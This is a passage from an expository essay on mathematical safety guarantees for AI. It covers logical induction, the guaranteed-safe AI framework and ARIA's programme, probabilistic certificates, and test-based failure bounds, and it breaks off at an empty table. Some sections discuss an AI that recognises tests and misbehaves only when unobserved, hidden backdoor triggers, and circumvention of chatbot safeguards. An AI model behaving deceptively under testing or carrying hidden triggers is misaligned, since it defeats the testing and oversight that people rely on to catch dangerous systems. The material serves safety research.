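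The last group of theorems concerns the probabilities the algorithm assigns to statements about itself. Yudkowsky's chain of proofs had to assume that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent. A logical inductor can't prove this either, but if the axioms are consistent, the probability it assigns to "no proof of up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction" approaches 1 as n increases, for any computable function f, however fast f grows. The probability it assigns to the unrestricted claim of consistency again stays below 1.

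The algorithm can also price statements about its own future prices. Its current price for a statement converges to the price it expects to set later, so it doesn't predict that it will change its mind in a particular direction. Roughly, if it assumes that its later probability for a statement will be above 95%, its current probability on that assumption is at least 95%. It can also price paradoxical statements. For a series of statements of the form "the price of this statement on day n will be below 80 cents", the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, so closely that no trader can profit by betting on which side of 80 cents it will fall.

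This is the closest the programme came to an AI that trusts its later self without a proof. But the theorem covers only the same algorithm after more days of computation. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that rewrites its own code, and such an AI may no longer be running that algorithm.

### No guarantee for any given day

All these results describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its prices in any way on a finite number of days. Their example is setting every price to zero on day 23. Somebody could also set the price of "this program will exceed the dose cap" to zero every day for a million years, and it would still be a logical inductor. The algorithm they built doesn't do this, but the theorems follow from the criterion alone, so they also hold for a version that does.

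Garrabrant and colleagues show that no program can take any provable statement and any margin of error and name a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1. Suppose one could. Then, for any statement, a computer could search for a proof and, at the same time, try smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the named one on which the price was outside the margin. If the statement has a proof, only the first search will succeed. If it has none, the price converges to something below 1, so the second search will succeed for some margin. The computer could therefore decide, for any statement, whether it is provable, which is known to be impossible.

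This limit applies to every logical inductor whose axioms can describe computations, so better engineering can't remove it. The limit doesn't rule out useful waiting times for narrower classes of statements. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest studying the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence, but they do not work it out.

The algorithm is far too slow to use. It searches for prices in no sensible order, and checking one set of prices for 100 statements by brute force may require considering 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of true and false. The learning is slow too. In the example of the 7s, suppose that each day is long enough to compute one more digit of π. The 300 digits in the table would then take 10³⁰⁰ days. A "day" is only a round of computation and could be very short, but even at a billion rounds a second, running for the age of the universe would have settled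 only 26 of them. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Logical induction therefore gives an asymptotic guarantee that is weaker than the one for the hospital's running tally of simulated overdoses. Statistical methods can estimate how far off that tally is likely to be after ten million pump-years, but there is no general way to make a similar estimate for a logical inductor.

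The logical induction guarantee is also about beliefs. A logical inductor only sets prices, so the guarantee bears on harm only if somebody writes down a statement about harm and acts on its price. Even then, a price of 1 in a million for "the program will exceed the cap in the next hour" would not be a sound bound. The program either will exceed the cap or it won't, and the price may be badly wrong for that particular hour.

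The market analogy slightly obscures how weak this guarantee is when a single error can be fatal. A trader's losses must stay within a limit, and a logical inductor's prices can be badly wrong only a limited number of times for each kind of prediction the theorems cover. That standard is reasonable for a reasoner who can lose some money and carry on, but it is poor for preventing an overdose and useless for preventing the end of the world.

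### Criticisms and later work

The logical induction criterion tests a set of prices against one process of proving theorems. One online critic argued that it should require an algorithm to succeed against every such process, since an algorithm tailored to a single process could rely on foreknowledge of its theorems and learn nothing. The algorithm that MIRI's researchers built does work for any process, so the objection applies only to the criterion.

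Others questioned whether learning from a track record is the right way to judge a mathematical statement. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts logical induction, which gives more weight to methods that have done well, with an approach that estimates a quantity from an explicit argument about it. This second approach, which is also meant to produce estimates for neural networks, builds on a 2022 suggestion by Christiano and colleagues to treat two quantities as independent unless there is an argument that they are not. If a trader has predicted a thousand digits of π well, that is some reason to trust its prediction of the next one. The difference between the approaches matters for safety because no trader has a record on a disaster that can happen only once. An argument about the disaster's causes can at least be examined, though it may well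 be wrong.

Logical induction also leaves open how to make decisions. The algorithm doesn't choose which statements are worth thinking about, or spend more effort on those that a decision depends on. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear how the algorithm handles impossible suppositions, the problem that Soares and Fallenstein raised.

MIRI hoped to use the theory more than to run the algorithm. *Logical Induction* (Critch, 2016), a set of seminar slides by one of the theory's co-authors, lists improving the theory and using it "to ask new questions about AI alignment" among the ways forward. Critch argued that existing ideas about incentives, competition and the pursuit of goals assume agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs, and that better ideas are needed for real agents. He also expected other approaches to AI alignment (making an AI's goals and behaviour match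 what people intend) to run into logical uncertainty eventually.

Researchers still use the idea this way ten years later. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents logical induction as "one answer" to a problem about programs that can read one another's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Its search for a proof is limited, and if it finds none, it cannot act on good evidence that falls short of proof. Probabilities for unproved statements would let it use that evidence.

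Vanessa Kosoy's 2017 paper on forecasting with incomplete models takes the mathematics further from logic, using imaginary gamblers to constrain forecasts when the available models describe only some features of the data. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites both her paper and the original work on logical induction. But *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* concludes that philosophers have no computable probability function for arithmetic that follows the logical structure of arithmetic in a natural way. A logical inductor does not contradict this, because its prices on any one day are computable but not coherent, and its limiting prices are coherent but not computable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* suggests assigning probabilities to "impossible worlds", sets of statements that may contradict one another. The traders' plausible worlds in logical induction are already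 of this kind.

MIRI itself moved on. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

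## Guaranteed-safe AI: a bound on harm relative to a world model

In May 2024, four months after MIRI's announcement, seventeen researchers proposed another route to a guarantee. They included David Dalrymple and three prominent scientists who had warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. At the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, these four had noticed that their plans were similar. The group wanted to define what the plans had in common, a combination of world model, specification and verifier, and to argue that dangerous AI systems need it. They thought a problem-solving program from 1961 was arguably the first to use this combination.

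### What testing leaves open

Developers mostly judge a new model by testing it with a set of questions or asking a "red team" of skilled users to make it misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can reveal a danger but can't rule one out. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger in a model that would be as hard to find as a secret key is to guess.

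They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison understates the value of testing a little, since engineers presumably also learned from the bridges that fell.

Tests can support a statistical guarantee only under conditions like those tested, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI itself to change the conditions. A deceptive system might also recognize a test and behave well until it ended. With a world model, developers can reason about situations that nobody has tried. For example, the proof about the pump's limiter covers every rate the AI might request.

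Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, also argues that a test covers a finite list of questions, while people can use a model in far more ways than any list contains. He wanted an upper bound on the probability of harm that holds for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.

### The definition in words and in symbols

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a specification and a verifier. They require the specification to express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

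The guarantee can be a proof, an upper bound on a probability, an asymptotic guarantee "or other comparable assurance". An appendix gives a formal version with four objects, and the table shows how they apply to the infusion pump.

| Object | What it is | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Policy π | A rule that takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns probabilities for its next action | The AI and its limiter, which choose the next rate |
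| World model m | A function that takes the state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation | The drug equation, with the three possible faults |
| Specification ψ | A function that gives each pair of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1 | The highest probability, within the model, of a dangerous overdose in a year |
| Verifier V | An algorithm that computes or estimates that number and returns a set of values | The sum of the fault probabilities, which gives a range from 0 to 0.9 in a million |

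The system counts as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies in a "permissible set". If the hospital permits any value from 0 to 1 in a million, the pump qualifies.

The world model returns a set of distributions because its designers may not know the exact probabilities. The pump's engineers know only that the limiter breaks with probability *at most* 0.3 in a million, so their set includes every distribution that fits this limit.

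The formal version is precise, but it leaves out two of the three verbal criteria that would make the guarantee worth having. It doesn't require the world model to cover all the relevant effects, so a model of the pump's battery alone would satisfy it. It also doesn't restrict the permissible set, so if that set runs from 0 to 1, every system passes.

In a footnote to the formal version, Dalrymple and colleagues allow a verifier that never stops and produces better and better estimates. As printed, their condition requires the set of values at any time to lie inside the set at every later time, so the range can only widen. They presumably meant the reverse. But if the range can only narrow, and closes in on the true value, it must always contain that value, so every range along the way is already a sound bound. The hospital's running tally of simulated overdoses fluctuates, so the corrected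 formal version would exclude it, although the definition in words admits it as an asymptotic guarantee.

### Three ladders

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The levels run from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers. The table shows some of the levels, with examples for the pump.

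| Level | Meaning | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
| World model 0 | No model, only assumptions buried in the training data | An AI trained on past doses |
| World model 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network that predicts the patient's response |
| World model 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The drug equation, checked by pharmacologists |
| World model 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | A model of the body's chemistry derived from physics |
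| World model 5 | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world | "The limiter's program never outputs a rate above kVL" |
| Specification 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | "Do not harm the patient" |
| Specification 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties | C stays at or below L |
| Specification 4 | Logic that relies on neural networks for some human concepts | No dose while a network judges the patient too drowsy |
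| Specification 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | (Far more than a pump needs) |
| Verifier 1 | Improvised tests | Engineers try some doses |
| Verifier 7 | A search that looks first where danger seems likely and would eventually cover every case | A simulation that starts with the frailest patients |
| Verifier 9 | A sound bound | At most 0.9 in a million |
| Verifier 10 | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check | The argument that the limiter keeps C at or below L |

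The lowest and highest levels of the ladder for world models have no world model. At level 5, the highest, this is a strength, because a claim that is true in every possible world doesn't depend on describing the actual world correctly. But any dose of a drug is fatal in some conceivable world, so a level 5 claim about a dosing program can only cover what the program does, not what happens to the patient. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest mixing levels within one system, with the strictest for parts such as sensors and looser ones for anything social.

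Level 4 has limits too. Even a perfect model of physics can't predict whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells that have to be measured. The levels are also sometimes hard to apply. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-built engineering models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5, but the pump's equation is hand-built and fits their description of level 3.

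"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" answers the worry that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. That seems plausible, but the model inside such an AI might be one that nobody can read, which would put it at level 1. The safety plan needs a model that is both accurate and open to inspection, and the paper concedes that the two may conflict for human behaviour. It suggests listing all the ways a person might behave and requiring the system to be safe whichever one occurs.

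Guaranteed-safe AI's advantage over Friendly AI is clearest on the specification ladder, where Yudkowsky's plan needed something close to level 7 and the pump needs only level 3. The lower levels are easier to reach but also easier to satisfy in ways people didn't intend. For example, a pump that delivers nothing keeps C below L all year but leaves the patient in agony. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm may work well until an AI starts optimizing for it, when it can stop matching what people meant.

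Dalrymple and colleagues start from a definition of harm that scores outcomes from 0 to 1. An action causes harm if its outcome scores below some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose death scores 0, untreated pain 0.5 and comfort 1. An AI that gives too little painkiller then harms the patient if the default is 0.9, but not if it is 0.4. The default is part of the model, so someone has to choose it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that applying the definition to a complex world is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

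### How far the word "guarantee" stretches

Dalrymple and colleagues write, "To obtain strong guarantees, we need a verifier at Level 8, 9, or 10." But their definition also allows estimates at levels 6 and 7, which become correct only in the limit.

If the pump's true risk within the model were five times what the hospital permits, the running tally could still be zero after 100,000 simulated pump-years. Because zero is in the permissible set, the hospital could then call the pump guaranteed safe under the definition in words, and the claim would be badly wrong.

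Dalrymple and colleagues offer the asymptotic form especially for cases where nobody can find a proof or formally define the desired behaviour. Settling for an estimate is a practical concession when no proof can be found. The second case is odd, because an estimate needs something definite to converge on. If nobody can define harm, the estimate will converge on whatever substitute somebody supplies, such as a neural network's classification of what is harmful.

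Levels 6 and 7 therefore differ little from thorough testing in a simulator. Level 5 already includes automated searches that use the system's internal states to find failures, and level 6 adds a guarantee about what would happen if the search never ended. The remaining difference is the explicit world model, which other people can read and dispute. That is useful, but most people would expect more from the word "guaranteed".

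Dalrymple and colleagues want a portfolio of methods because nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive. The weaker methods, which take less work, would be available while researchers develop the rest. The definition would be clearer if it gave these weaker methods a different name, but the shared name does not make the whole approach faulty.

### Checks while the system is running

In practice, the AI proposes an action, and the system carries it out only if the verifier approves. For the pump, the AI might propose a schedule for the next hour. If the verifier can't show that the schedule is safe, a simple backup controller takes over and delivers a cautious fixed rate. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a backup because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't be switched off safely.

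They also recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong. If the patient's breathing slows when the model predicts it will not, the backup takes over. This reduces the risk of an overdose when the model is wrong, which a tighter bound cannot do. Monitoring works only if the sign appears early enough and somebody thought to measure it.

Designers can also limit how long each approval lasts, because checking safety one hour ahead is much easier than checking it a year ahead. Small risks still accumulate over a year of hourly approvals, so the gain comes from using fresh measurements each hour.

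The examples that Dalrymple and colleagues give vary widely in how ready they are. For translating a program from one language to another, the specification is that the two programs do the same thing, and researchers have already solved some simple cases. For a medical AI, the specification is that it should diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, but it doesn't say how to formalize this goal. The DNA synthesis example falls in between. The AI would approve a sequence only if the risk of harmful uses stayed below a cautious limit, relative to a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, and writing that model would be most of the work.

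### The UK's programme

Dalrymple was by then running a research programme on the idea at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research. He had argued in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) that testing would not be reliable enough to certify powerful AI and that researchers were neglecting proof. He conceded that formally verifying a fully general AI might be impossible, so he proposed using such an AI to write specifications for particular tasks, along with solutions that people could certify.

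ARIA's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, was to build a "gatekeeper" that kept an AI agent within agreed limits. ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted to those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The 2024 plan had three parts: software for writing world models and checking proofs, £18 million for a single organization to train AI systems that could write the models and proofs, and trials in areas such as electricity grids. Dalrymple also listed medical device control as a possible area.

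His example of a specification was an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. For the pump, doing nothing means giving no painkiller, so leaving a patient in pain would not count as harm.

The first version of the plan aimed for sound bounds. After asking for feedback, Dalrymple widened it to include estimates that are correct only in the limit, if the method also used adversarial training, which looks for the cases most likely to fail. He described the new range as verifier levels 7 to 9, which starts one level below what he and his colleagues had said strong guarantees require.

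Dalrymple also hoped the programme would change international politics. In a simple game-theoretic model, he asked when rival countries and companies would have reason to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He concluded that they might if people believed this approach would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. He put the prevailing belief at 30 years and 3%. These figures were modelling assumptions, not measurements, but they explain why he wanted a commercially valuable demonstration as well as a theorem.

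### The change of course

In November 2025 ARIA stopped looking for an organization to receive the £18 million and redirected the money to the software tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon be able to do much of what the new team would have trained AI to do.

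He also thought a small proof checker would be good for training AI, because code with a proof has to be right in every case, not just the cases tested. He said this makes the checker harder to cheat than tests, though the bugs that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026 show that cheating is still possible.

ARIA then cancelled the next round of trials on physical systems, which were supposed to show that people could use powerful AI through a verified channel at much lower risk than through a general chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, this plan relied on the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available, which rapid progress had falsified. The gatekeeper therefore has a limit that is not mathematical, since it constrains only the AI that people choose to put behind it.

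Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen researchers, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis she published in May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and to build tools that let many AI agents produce verified software quickly. In August 2026 ARIA moved Dalrymple's research area, Mathematics for Safe AI, into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, without cutting any active funding. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

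### The guarantee it now seeks

ARIA's current call for proposals asks for important software components whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A threat model describes what an attacker can do. The call is worth £20 million, with about £2.5–3.5 million for each team, according to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*. ARIA has already funded eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

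This is a stronger kind of certainty about a narrower claim. On the ladders, the proofs would be at verifier level 9, with hand-written specifications of limited properties and the threat model as the world model. The result would be more like seL4 than a bound on harm. A proof that a firewall never lets through an unauthorized message doesn't establish how likely anyone is to get hurt, and the call doesn't require a probability of harm.

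Ammann keeps the larger aim in the May 2026 thesis. She still gives an upper bound on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing, as an example of a specification, and she lists medical-device controllers as a possible application. For subjects such as epidemics and the climate, where scientists disagree about causes, she suggests that the target may have to shift from correctness to consistency. That would be a weaker guarantee, since a consistent model can still be wrong.

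She also expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. ARIA's call includes one way to do this. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each verified system. The programme began from the view that testing could not certify powerful AI, but here the red team's attacks serve to find gaps in the specification or the threat model. If the red team breaks into a component whose proof is correct, one of these left something out, as the models behind earlier proofs left out Spectre.

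## How harm bounds are computed: certificates, tests and estimates

The infusion pump's bound of 1 in a million came from adding three fault probabilities that the engineers already had. Often nobody has such figures, because the danger comes from many small random changes adding up, as when a drug level drifts a little every hour. Engineers can then calculate a bound from a model of those changes, infer one from successful tests, or accept an unproven estimate.

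### A function that does not rise on average

Suppose a patient's drug level rises by 1 unit each hour with probability 0.4 and falls by 1 unit with probability 0.6. Let x be the change in level since the start, and suppose x = 10 is dangerous. How likely is x ever to reach 10? A simulation can cover only a limited number of hours, but a short calculation can cover all future hours.

Give each level x the value 1.5^x. The starting level then has the value 1 and the dangerous level has the value 1.5^10, or about 57.7. From any level x, the average value an hour later is

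0.4 × 1.5^(x+1) + 0.6 × 1.5^(x−1) = 1.5^x × (0.6 + 0.4) = 1.5^x

so on average the value neither rises nor falls. Now imagine a huge number of such patients, and stop the clock for each one who reaches 10. The average value across all of them stays at 1 for ever. Each stopped patient contributes 57.7 to that average and nobody contributes less than zero, so at most 1 patient in 57.7 can ever be stopped. The probability of ever reaching 10 is therefore at most 1.5^(−10), or about 1.7%.

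A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. A supermartingale that never goes below zero gives a bound of this kind for any random system. It is a certificate, a mathematical object whose validity implies the claimed property. Certificates are hard to find but easy to check, and checking 1.5^x took one line of algebra.

Finding a good function takes more work. The function 1.2^x also qualifies, because its average falls by 2% an hour, but it only shows that the probability is at most 16%. The function 2^x would give a bound of 0.1%, but its average rises by 10% an hour, so the argument doesn't apply. In this example 1.5^x is the best choice and its bound equals the true probability, but most certificates give looser bounds.

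The calculation allows x to fall without limit, which a real drug level can't do. Suppose instead that the patient starts with no drug in the blood, so x cannot go below 0. When x is 0, the average value of 1.5^x an hour later is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2, which is higher than its current value of 1, so 1.5^x is no longer a supermartingale and the bound no longer holds. Although the 0.4 is unchanged, the risk of reaching 10 rises from 1.7% to 100%, because the level keeps returning to 0 and can climb again from there. It takes 800 hours on average to reach 10.

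Engineers can still calculate a limit for a fixed period. The average value rises by at most 0.2 an hour, so the probability of reaching 10 within N hours is at most

(1 + 0.2N) / 57.7

The bound is about 10% for one day. From the 284th hour it is above 1 and therefore vacuous. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) make a similar allowance in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*. They use a different certificate function for each number of steps remaining and subtract the slack in every step from the probability they can guarantee.

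### Certificates that a neural network learns

The right function for a complicated system is too hard to guess. One established method searches only among polynomials that are sums of squares, such as x² − 2x + 1, which equals (x − 1)² and so can never be negative. This turns the search into a kind of optimization problem that computers solve well. Mazouz and colleagues use this method, and *StochasticBarrier.jl* (2026), a toolbox for computing such bounds, reports running orders of magnitude faster than older toolboxes in its own benchmarks. But polynomials of manageable size don't work for every system.

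A neural network is a more flexible form of certificate. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) shows how to prove that a controller trained in the ordinary way, with no guarantee, reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe state, with a probability of at least, say, 99.9999%. The proof needs a function that is at most 1 wherever the system may start, is at least 1 million in every unsafe state, and falls on average by some fixed amount at each step until the system reaches the goal. For the system to enter an unsafe state, the function would have to rise from at most 1 to at least 1 million. Because it falls on average, the probability of that is at most one in a million.

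One program trains a network to behave like such a function. A second program, the verifier, looks for states where the conditions fail, and the first program trains on these states to adjust both the certificate and the controller. They repeat this until the verifier finds no violations. The whole guarantee comes from that final check. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that a learned certificate carries no guarantee of its own, because the network only approximates the required function. Ammann sees this as a reason to fund such methods, since AI can do the difficult search while the checker stays small and trusted.

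The final check takes a lot of computation because it has to cover infinitely many states. The verifier divides them into small cells, tests one point in each, and requires a margin big enough to cover any change within the cell. Steeper functions need smaller cells, and a function that climbs from 1 to 1 million is very steep. Badings and colleagues trained their network on the logarithm instead, which climbs only from 0 to 13.8, and found a tighter way to calculate steepness. On four test problems with two state variables each, they proved 99.9999% in average times of 42 to 175 seconds. Their version of the earlier method could not get past 80% on one of these, a pendulum.

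State variables are the numbers needed to describe the system at one moment, and each extra one makes the problem much harder. With three state variables, Badings and colleagues proved bounds of 99.9999% on one problem and 99.99% on another, in under ten minutes. With four, they proved 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in 5 of 10 runs.

### The largest systems so far

In 2026 several groups combined the training and checking of certificates. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses a training score that covers whole regions of states at once, so a score of zero proves that the certificate is valid. The certificate shows, without involving probability, that a system never enters an unsafe state.

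*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to random systems that change continuously. Its main test is a standard model in which larger values fluctuate more. The table shows the resources needed to prove that the system has at least a 95% probability of reaching its goal safely.

| State variables | Average time | Cells checked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 seconds | 607 |
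| 3 | 11 minutes | 7,319 |
| 4 | 71 minutes | 61,228 |
| 5 | 32 hours | 342,208 |

The method used for comparison ran out of memory at three variables. Training a controller and its certificate for a simplified model of NASA's XV-15 aircraft as it changes from hovering to forward flight took 23 hours. The bounds are sound, but they allow a failure rate of 5%, far above 1 in a million.

Kong and colleagues then handled ten variables in 94 seconds by giving up part of the guarantee. They checked a million randomly chosen states instead of dividing up the whole space. With near certainty, the certificate's conditions hold everywhere except in a region containing at most 0.013% of the states. The resulting figure of 99.9994% is valid only if the conditions hold in that region too. Even a region that small can matter a great deal if the system often passes through it.

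Engineers can certify much larger systems when those systems have a helpful structure. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, studied monotone systems, in which a higher state or input now never leads to a lower state later. In the pump's model, more drug in the blood now never means less in an hour. Engineers can therefore check every concentration between 3 and 4 by checking only 3 and 4.

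This let Alavi and colleagues certify a network of 13,659 oscillators, connected like a large electricity grid, in 13 minutes using 13,666 simulator calls. A traffic network with 1,000 state variables took 9 minutes. For both networks, one rival method failed to find a certificate within 12 hours and another ran out of memory.

The answer here is yes or no, with no probability. A yes means the simulated system stays safe under any disturbance within a stated range. The method also requires that danger come from too much of something, as it does with drug concentrations and traffic density. Alavi and colleagues assume from the system's known physics that it is monotone. A drug that makes the liver clear it faster would break that assumption, and the certificate would not show this. They point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the larger one may include dangerous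 behaviour that the real system never shows.

For large systems without this structure, the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) recommends dividing the network into parts, certifying each part, and proving that the certificates combine. It describes certifying the whole system at once as suited mainly to systems with a moderate number of variables.

### What tests without a failure can show

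Testing doesn't require a model of the system, so it works for a pump or a language model of any size. As with the hospital's pump-years, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under those conditions is at most 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If they then repair the fault, they have a new system, and strictly they should start counting again.

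In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this kind of reasoning to life-critical software, such as flight controls with a required failure rate of 1 in a billion per hour. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take 342,000 years with one copy of the system, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could establish such a rate by testing.

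Redundancy can reduce the testing needed if the redundant systems fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that detects objects with several types of sensor, whose failure rates can then be multiplied. Two independent systems that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would fail together about once in a billion hours. Testing each system to its own rate takes 95,000 hours, which 100 copies could complete in 40 days. But the multiplication is valid only if the two systems hardly ever fail for the same reason, and showing this by testing again takes 3 billion hours. Butler and Finelli made this objection to having separate teams write several versions of the same program.

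The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which start from an initial opinion and update it with evidence. For someone who begins with almost no opinion about a program's reliability, the probability that it will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 10,000. To be confident that a program will survive a billion hours, one needs to have seen it run for roughly a billion hours without failing, or to have had good reasons for confidence before it was run. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining testing with evidence from the program's structure and from good engineering practice would help, but not nearly enough.

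Testers can accumulate hours faster with AI than with aircraft, because they can run far more copies of software. A million simulated copies would complete 3 billion hours in 125 days. But the result would describe the AI's behavior in the simulator, which becomes part of the trusted base. The trials also might not be independent, since copies of the same AI in similar situations tend to make the same mistake or none. A million copies would then count as far fewer than a million independent trials.

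### When the system can recognize a test

The 3/n rule also assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in the tests, which may not be true of an AI that can recognize a test. The effect on the bound is easy to calculate. Let r be the share of real situations that the AI can tell apart from a test. In the worst case it fails in all of them, so the limit on its overall failure rate becomes

(1 − r) × 3/n + r

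With 3 million clean tests and an r of 1%, this is about 1%, or 10,000 times the figure from the tests alone. More tests of the same kind would not lower it.

Clean tests also provide no evidence against the suspicion that an AI is deceptive and misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it. Such an AI would pass every test, as would a safe one, so a 1% suspicion stays at 1%. For the pump, by contrast, 50 pump-years without an overdose nearly ruled out a serious flaw. Testers can reduce r by drawing their tests from real use, but they have no simple way to measure how much they have reduced it.

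### Proofs about a small network

Another approach is to examine the network's own calculations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to pick the largest number from a short list. They wanted to prove that a network answers correctly at least a given share of the time, which also proves an upper bound on its error rate.

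The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, there are about 17 million lists, few enough for a computer to check. For a language model given a page of text, there are too many possible inputs for any computer to check. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the network works, for example that one part pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output.

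Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what they called structureless errors. A trained network never carries out its method exactly, and the small deviations follow no pattern that a short proof could describe, so the proof has to assume the worst case for each one and add them all up.

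Suppose there are 10,000 deviations, each at most 0.01 in size. In the worst case they all point the same way and add up to 100. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. A proof has to allow for 100, which could easily make the bound vacuous, even though nearly everyone would expect a total close to 1.

### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants a disciplined way to make that bet. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the rule mentioned earlier, that two quantities count as independent until somebody finds a reason they are not.

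Suppose a pump harms a patient only if two checks both miss an error, and each misses 1 error in 1,000. If their failures are presumed independent, the estimated chance that both miss an error is 1 in a million. If somebody then notices that both checks read the same sensor, which gives wrong readings 1 time in 10,000, the estimate rises to about 1 in 10,000. Another discovery might lower it again. Unlike a valid proof, an estimate like this is open to revision by any new argument.

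The estimate comes from reasoning about the structure of the calculation, unlike a simulation or a logical inductor's price. Christiano and colleagues listed conditions that a good estimator should meet and described a simple candidate that proved inadequate. They left open their main question, whether any estimator could accept the arguments that mathematicians find convincing and reject the spurious ones. The question matters for safety because a developer, or an AI, could select only the true arguments that happen to lower the estimate.

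ARC researchers tested practical methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). They used transformers with one, two or four layers and asked how often each would choose a particular next word, given random inputs of a specified kind. To find the true frequencies, they ran the models on about 4 billion inputs. The words they studied appeared between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They then used each method to estimate these frequencies from only 65,536 runs, too few for most of the words to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

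One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare word, samples those more often, and corrects for the imbalance afterwards. In the drug example, swapping the two probabilities, so that the level rises with probability 0.6, makes every simulated patient reach 10 after ten more rises than falls. The correction for each is (0.4/0.6)^10, or 1.7%, so a single simulated patient gives the exact answer. This works because the correction comes from the same function, 1.5^x, that served as the certificate. For a language model, nobody knows the ideal way to adjust the sampling, so the researchers had to search for it.

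The other method fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside the model that determine its choice of word, then extrapolates to the extreme values that would produce the rare word. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two in these tests. But importance sampling depends on finding examples that produce the rare word. If a model has a hidden trigger that is as hard to find as a secret key, the search will miss it and the estimate will be far too low. Extrapolation needs no such examples, so it might in principle detect the trigger.

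### What the methods can offer for a language-model agent

| Method | Status of the number | Largest example above | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
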